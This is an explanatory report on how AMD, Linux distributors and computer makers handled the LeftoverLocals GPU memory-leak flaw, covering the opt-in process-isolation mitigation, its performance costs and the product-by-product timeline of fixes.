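AMD had known of the flaw for four months when it became public on 16 January 2024, and it confirmed to the researchers that its devices were still affected. It published its bulletin, AMD-SB-6010, the same day. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Exposed to ‘LeftoverLocals’ Attack via Vulnerable AMD, Apple, Qualcomm GPUs*, AMD planned to release mitigations in March 2024 and leave them off by default.

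AMD missed that date. On 7 May it added the first tables of products and mitigations to the bulletin, and by 18 July 2025 it had revised the bulletin 11 times. Many of the revisions changed target dates or driver versions. In November 2024, for example, AMD changed a planned driver version from "24.x.y" to "25.x.y". AMD numbers its Radeon drivers by year, so the release had slipped into 2025. AMD does not explain the delays in the bulletin.

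AMD also changed its list of affected products. It added its Vega products in May 2024. In August it added two groups of Ryzen processors and removed another that it had found to be unaffected. Someone who checked the bulletin only on publication day could therefore have been wrong about whether their product was affected.

### How the mode works

The wipe in the open-source Mesa driver did not stop the leak because it ran as a separate kernel, and an attacker's listener could enter the queue between the victim's calculation and the wipe. The listener would then copy the victim's data before the wipe erased it. The attacker does not need this to work every time, because a stolen reply with a few missing words is still readable.

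AMD's new mode changes which processes can use the GPU and when. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes a feature that works this way. The driver gives one process at a time access to the part of the GPU that runs graphics and computing work. Before the next process starts, the GPU runs a small program called a cleaner shader, which erases what the last process left behind.

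In its bulletin, AMD mentions clearing only "registers", although LeftoverLocals leaks data from local memory. According to the Linux documentation, the cleaner shader clears both the registers and the Local Data Store, AMD's name for local memory.

The clearing probably works only if processes take turns. If two processes ran at the same time, one could start using a compute unit that the other had just left, before the GPU had cleared it.

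The cleaner shader is a separate program, like Mesa's wipe, but it is not queued with other work. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* reports that the GPU's firmware uses it to clean up between processes. A listener from another process should therefore be unable to run before the wipe. In principle, this meets Sorensen and Khlaaf's requirement that nothing run between the computation and the wipe.

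On Linux, an administrator turns the feature on by changing a value in the settings file *enforce_isolation*. On GPUs that can be divided into partitions, the administrator can turn it on for each partition separately. A second file runs the cleaner shader once, on request. The documentation suggests this for a computer with one user at a time, where the login software could clear the GPU whenever someone logs out. That would protect each user from the next, but not from another program running during the same session.

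### Is the Linux feature AMD's fix for LeftoverLocals?

The Linux process isolation feature is almost certainly the mitigation described in AMD's bulletin, although AMD's engineers do not name the flaw in the documentation or in the patches described here. The feature closely matches the bulletin's description: it stops processes from running in parallel, clears data between them, and is off until an administrator enables it. The timing also fits, since AMD's patch adding the documentation, *drm/amdgpu* (2024), was circulating on 7 November 2024, the day AMD updated the bulletin's entries for its MI300 chips. The first Linux patches for process isolation had also targeted AMD's Instinct data-centre chips.

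The cleaner shader's connection to LeftoverLocals was not obvious to outsiders. When AMD extended the shader to more GPUs, Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs* reported that the reason was unclear and suggested it might be a security flaw or a customer with particular concerns about security.

One message on a Linux mailing list does explicitly link the cleaner shader to LeftoverLocals. It contains a patch by the AMD engineer Srinivasan Shanmugam, who writes that the shader helps prevent data leakage but does not mention LeftoverLocals. A note below his text, written by a language model, recommends the patch for older versions of Linux and states that the feature "directly addresses" CVE-2023-4969. The note appears under a heading warning that the model's explanations "may be completely bogus". The match with AMD's bulletin is much better evidence of the link.

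### What the mode costs, and who pays

AMD gives no measurements, but it expects most of the slowdown to come from making processes take turns, and a smaller part from clearing the registers. The slowdown depends on how many processes would otherwise have run at the same time.

Suppose four people share a server, and each runs a job that needs a quarter of the GPU for 10 milliseconds. Without the mode, all four jobs can finish in 10 milliseconds. The mode makes them run one at a time, so the last finishes after 40 milliseconds and three quarters of the GPU sits idle. If each job filled the GPU, the four would take about 40 milliseconds either way, and the mode would add little time beyond the clearing.

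A PC that runs one demanding program at a time should lose little performance. But the Linux feature applies to graphics as well as computing, so a game or a language model would have to take turns on the GPU with the browser and the desktop. It is unclear how much the user would notice.

The mode is therefore likely to reduce performance most on servers that many people share, where the leak also matters most. A company that rents out parts of a GPU has a commercial reason to leave the mode off, and the customers whose data is at risk may be unable to check whether it is on.

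### When each product got it

AMD started with its data-centre chips, which are the most likely to be shared. It lists two kinds of protection for them. One, delivered through a driver on the host computer, separates virtual machines, the simulated computers into which a provider can divide a server. The other, delivered through AMD's ROCm software, separates processes within one machine.

| Product | Release | Date | Days since report | Days since publication |
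|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instinct MI300X | Host driver update | May 2024 | 236–266 | 106–136 |
| Instinct MI300X and MI300A | ROCm 6.2.4 | Not in the bulletin | – | – |
| Instinct MI250 and MI210 | ROCm 6.3.1 | Not in the bulletin | – | – |
| Instinct MI210 | Host driver 7.0.5 and a firmware update | 9 June 2025 | 640 | 510 |
| Radeon RX 7000 series | Windows driver 25.6.1 | 5 June 2025 | 636 | 506 |
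| Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 series | Windows driver 25.10.2 | 29 October 2025 | 782 | 652 |
| Vega graphics | Windows PRO Edition 26.Q1 | 21 January 2026 | 866 | 736 |

The Windows driver for the RX 7900 XT, which belongs to the RX 7000 series, came about 21 months (636 days) after the report. That was nearly five times the length of the embargo, and almost 17 months after the researchers had published working attack code. Linux users got a driver slightly earlier, on 21 May 2025. AMD lists that release for the RX 5000 and 6000 series too, so Linux users with those cards had the mode five months before Windows users did.

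The bulletin lists no public fix for some data-centre products. For the Instinct MI25 and several Radeon PRO cards, AMD tells customers to contact their representative.

In May 2026, the bulletin still listed October 2025 as the target for the RX 5000, RX 6000 and Vega drivers. AMD had met that target for the RX 5000 and RX 6000 series. AMD (2025) listed CVE-2023-4969 as fixed in the release notes for driver 25.10.2, marked "RDNA only". RDNA is the family of AMD GPU designs that began with the RX 5000 series. The driver supports both series, including the RX 6700 XT, which leaked data in the researchers' tests.

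Vega owners had to wait longer. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin about the separate register leak that Pustelnik and colleagues reported, offers the same operating mode as a remedy. AMD kept revising this bulletin after its last change to the LeftoverLocals one, and moved the target date for RX Vega cards to December 2025. In January 2026, AMD (2026) announced a mitigation for Vega and the older Polaris cards in PRO Edition 26.Q1, its Windows software for professional users. That release contains driver version 23.19.24.

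It is harder to tell whether consumer Vega cards received the mitigation. In the register bulletin, AMD lists a consumer release with the same driver number, Adrenalin 26.1.1, but puts it beside newer processors whose graphics are not Vega. This is probably a mistake in the table. In the general release notes for Adrenalin 26.1.1, AMD (2026) lists no Vega cards and does not mention the flaw. AMD released another driver for Vega and Polaris in May 2026, but according to *AMD Releases WHQL Drivers For Older Radeon Polaris And Vega GPUs*, it was meant to fix only an application fault. It may include the earlier mitigation, since new drivers usually build on old ones.

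The Vega driver did reach some ordinary laptops. Dell's *DSA-2024-051*, an advisory first published in August 2025 despite the "2024" in its number, lists fixed AMD drivers for dozens of Dell computers. Two laptop models got the same Windows driver build as PRO Edition's Vega package on 13 April 2026.

Computer makers can add to the delay. AMD advises owners of laptops and all-in-one PCs to use the manufacturer's drivers. Dell released these for two Alienware laptops with RX 7600M graphics on 20 April 2026, more than ten months after AMD's driver for the RX 7000 series. Chromebooks got fixes much sooner, since Google had announced its own mitigations for AMD chips for January 2024.

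### A fix that is off by default

There is a reasonable case for making the mode optional. An attacker needs to run a program on the victim's computer, and most people do not share their GPU with strangers. On a PC with one user, a malicious program can often read that person's files anyway, so reading leftover GPU data may add little. If AMD had turned the mode on for everyone, many users would have lost performance for protection they hardly needed.

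But an optional fix protects only those whose administrators know about it, and AMD has made this one hard to find. The bulletin refers administrators to release notes or product documentation for instructions, but the notes for driver 25.6.1, which brought the mode to the RX 7900 XT, do not mention the flaw, the mode, or how to enable it. The October notes list the flaw under "Fixed Issues" and give no instructions, so readers could easily assume that installing the driver is enough.

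An optional mode makes much more sense for home PCs than for shared servers. On a server with several users, an administrator who installs the update but doesn't turn on the mode is still vulnerable to the leak. AMD could have left the mode off for most customers and still put clear instructions in every release that included it.

### Red Hat and Ubuntu

Linux administrators often rely on their distributor to tell them about security fixes, but neither Red Hat nor Ubuntu has kept up with AMD's releases. Keshri (2023) opened an internal Red Hat report on the flaw, *CVE-2023-4969 hw*, six weeks before the flaw was made public. In late 2025, the report was still marked "NEW" and listed no fixed version. Its last public comment, from May 2024, mentions an AMD driver planned for that July.

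Red Hat's public page repeats AMD's advice to update the driver but does not mention that users must also turn on the mode. It also wrongly warns of crashes and exhausted memory, which are typical of a "memory leak" in the usual sense, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. LeftoverLocals exposes data in memory, and Red Hat's own severity score correctly shows no effect on availability.

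An Ubuntu maintainer provisionally assigned the flaw to the firmware package, without knowing whether AMD's fix would come as firmware. Ubuntu last updated its entry for the flaw more than two months after AMD published its first table of mitigations, but the note in that entry still refers to AMD's plans for March 2024.

Based on Shanmugam's patch, the fix appears to need both a new driver and new firmware. On the GPUs the patch covers, the Linux driver enables the cleaner shader only if three pieces of firmware are recent enough. An administrator with an up-to-date driver and old firmware could therefore turn on isolation without enabling the cleaner shader.

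In its bulletin, AMD gives no driver version for Vega cards on Linux and tells users to contact their distributor. Red Hat sends them back to AMD, and Ubuntu still lists the issue as awaiting more information from AMD.
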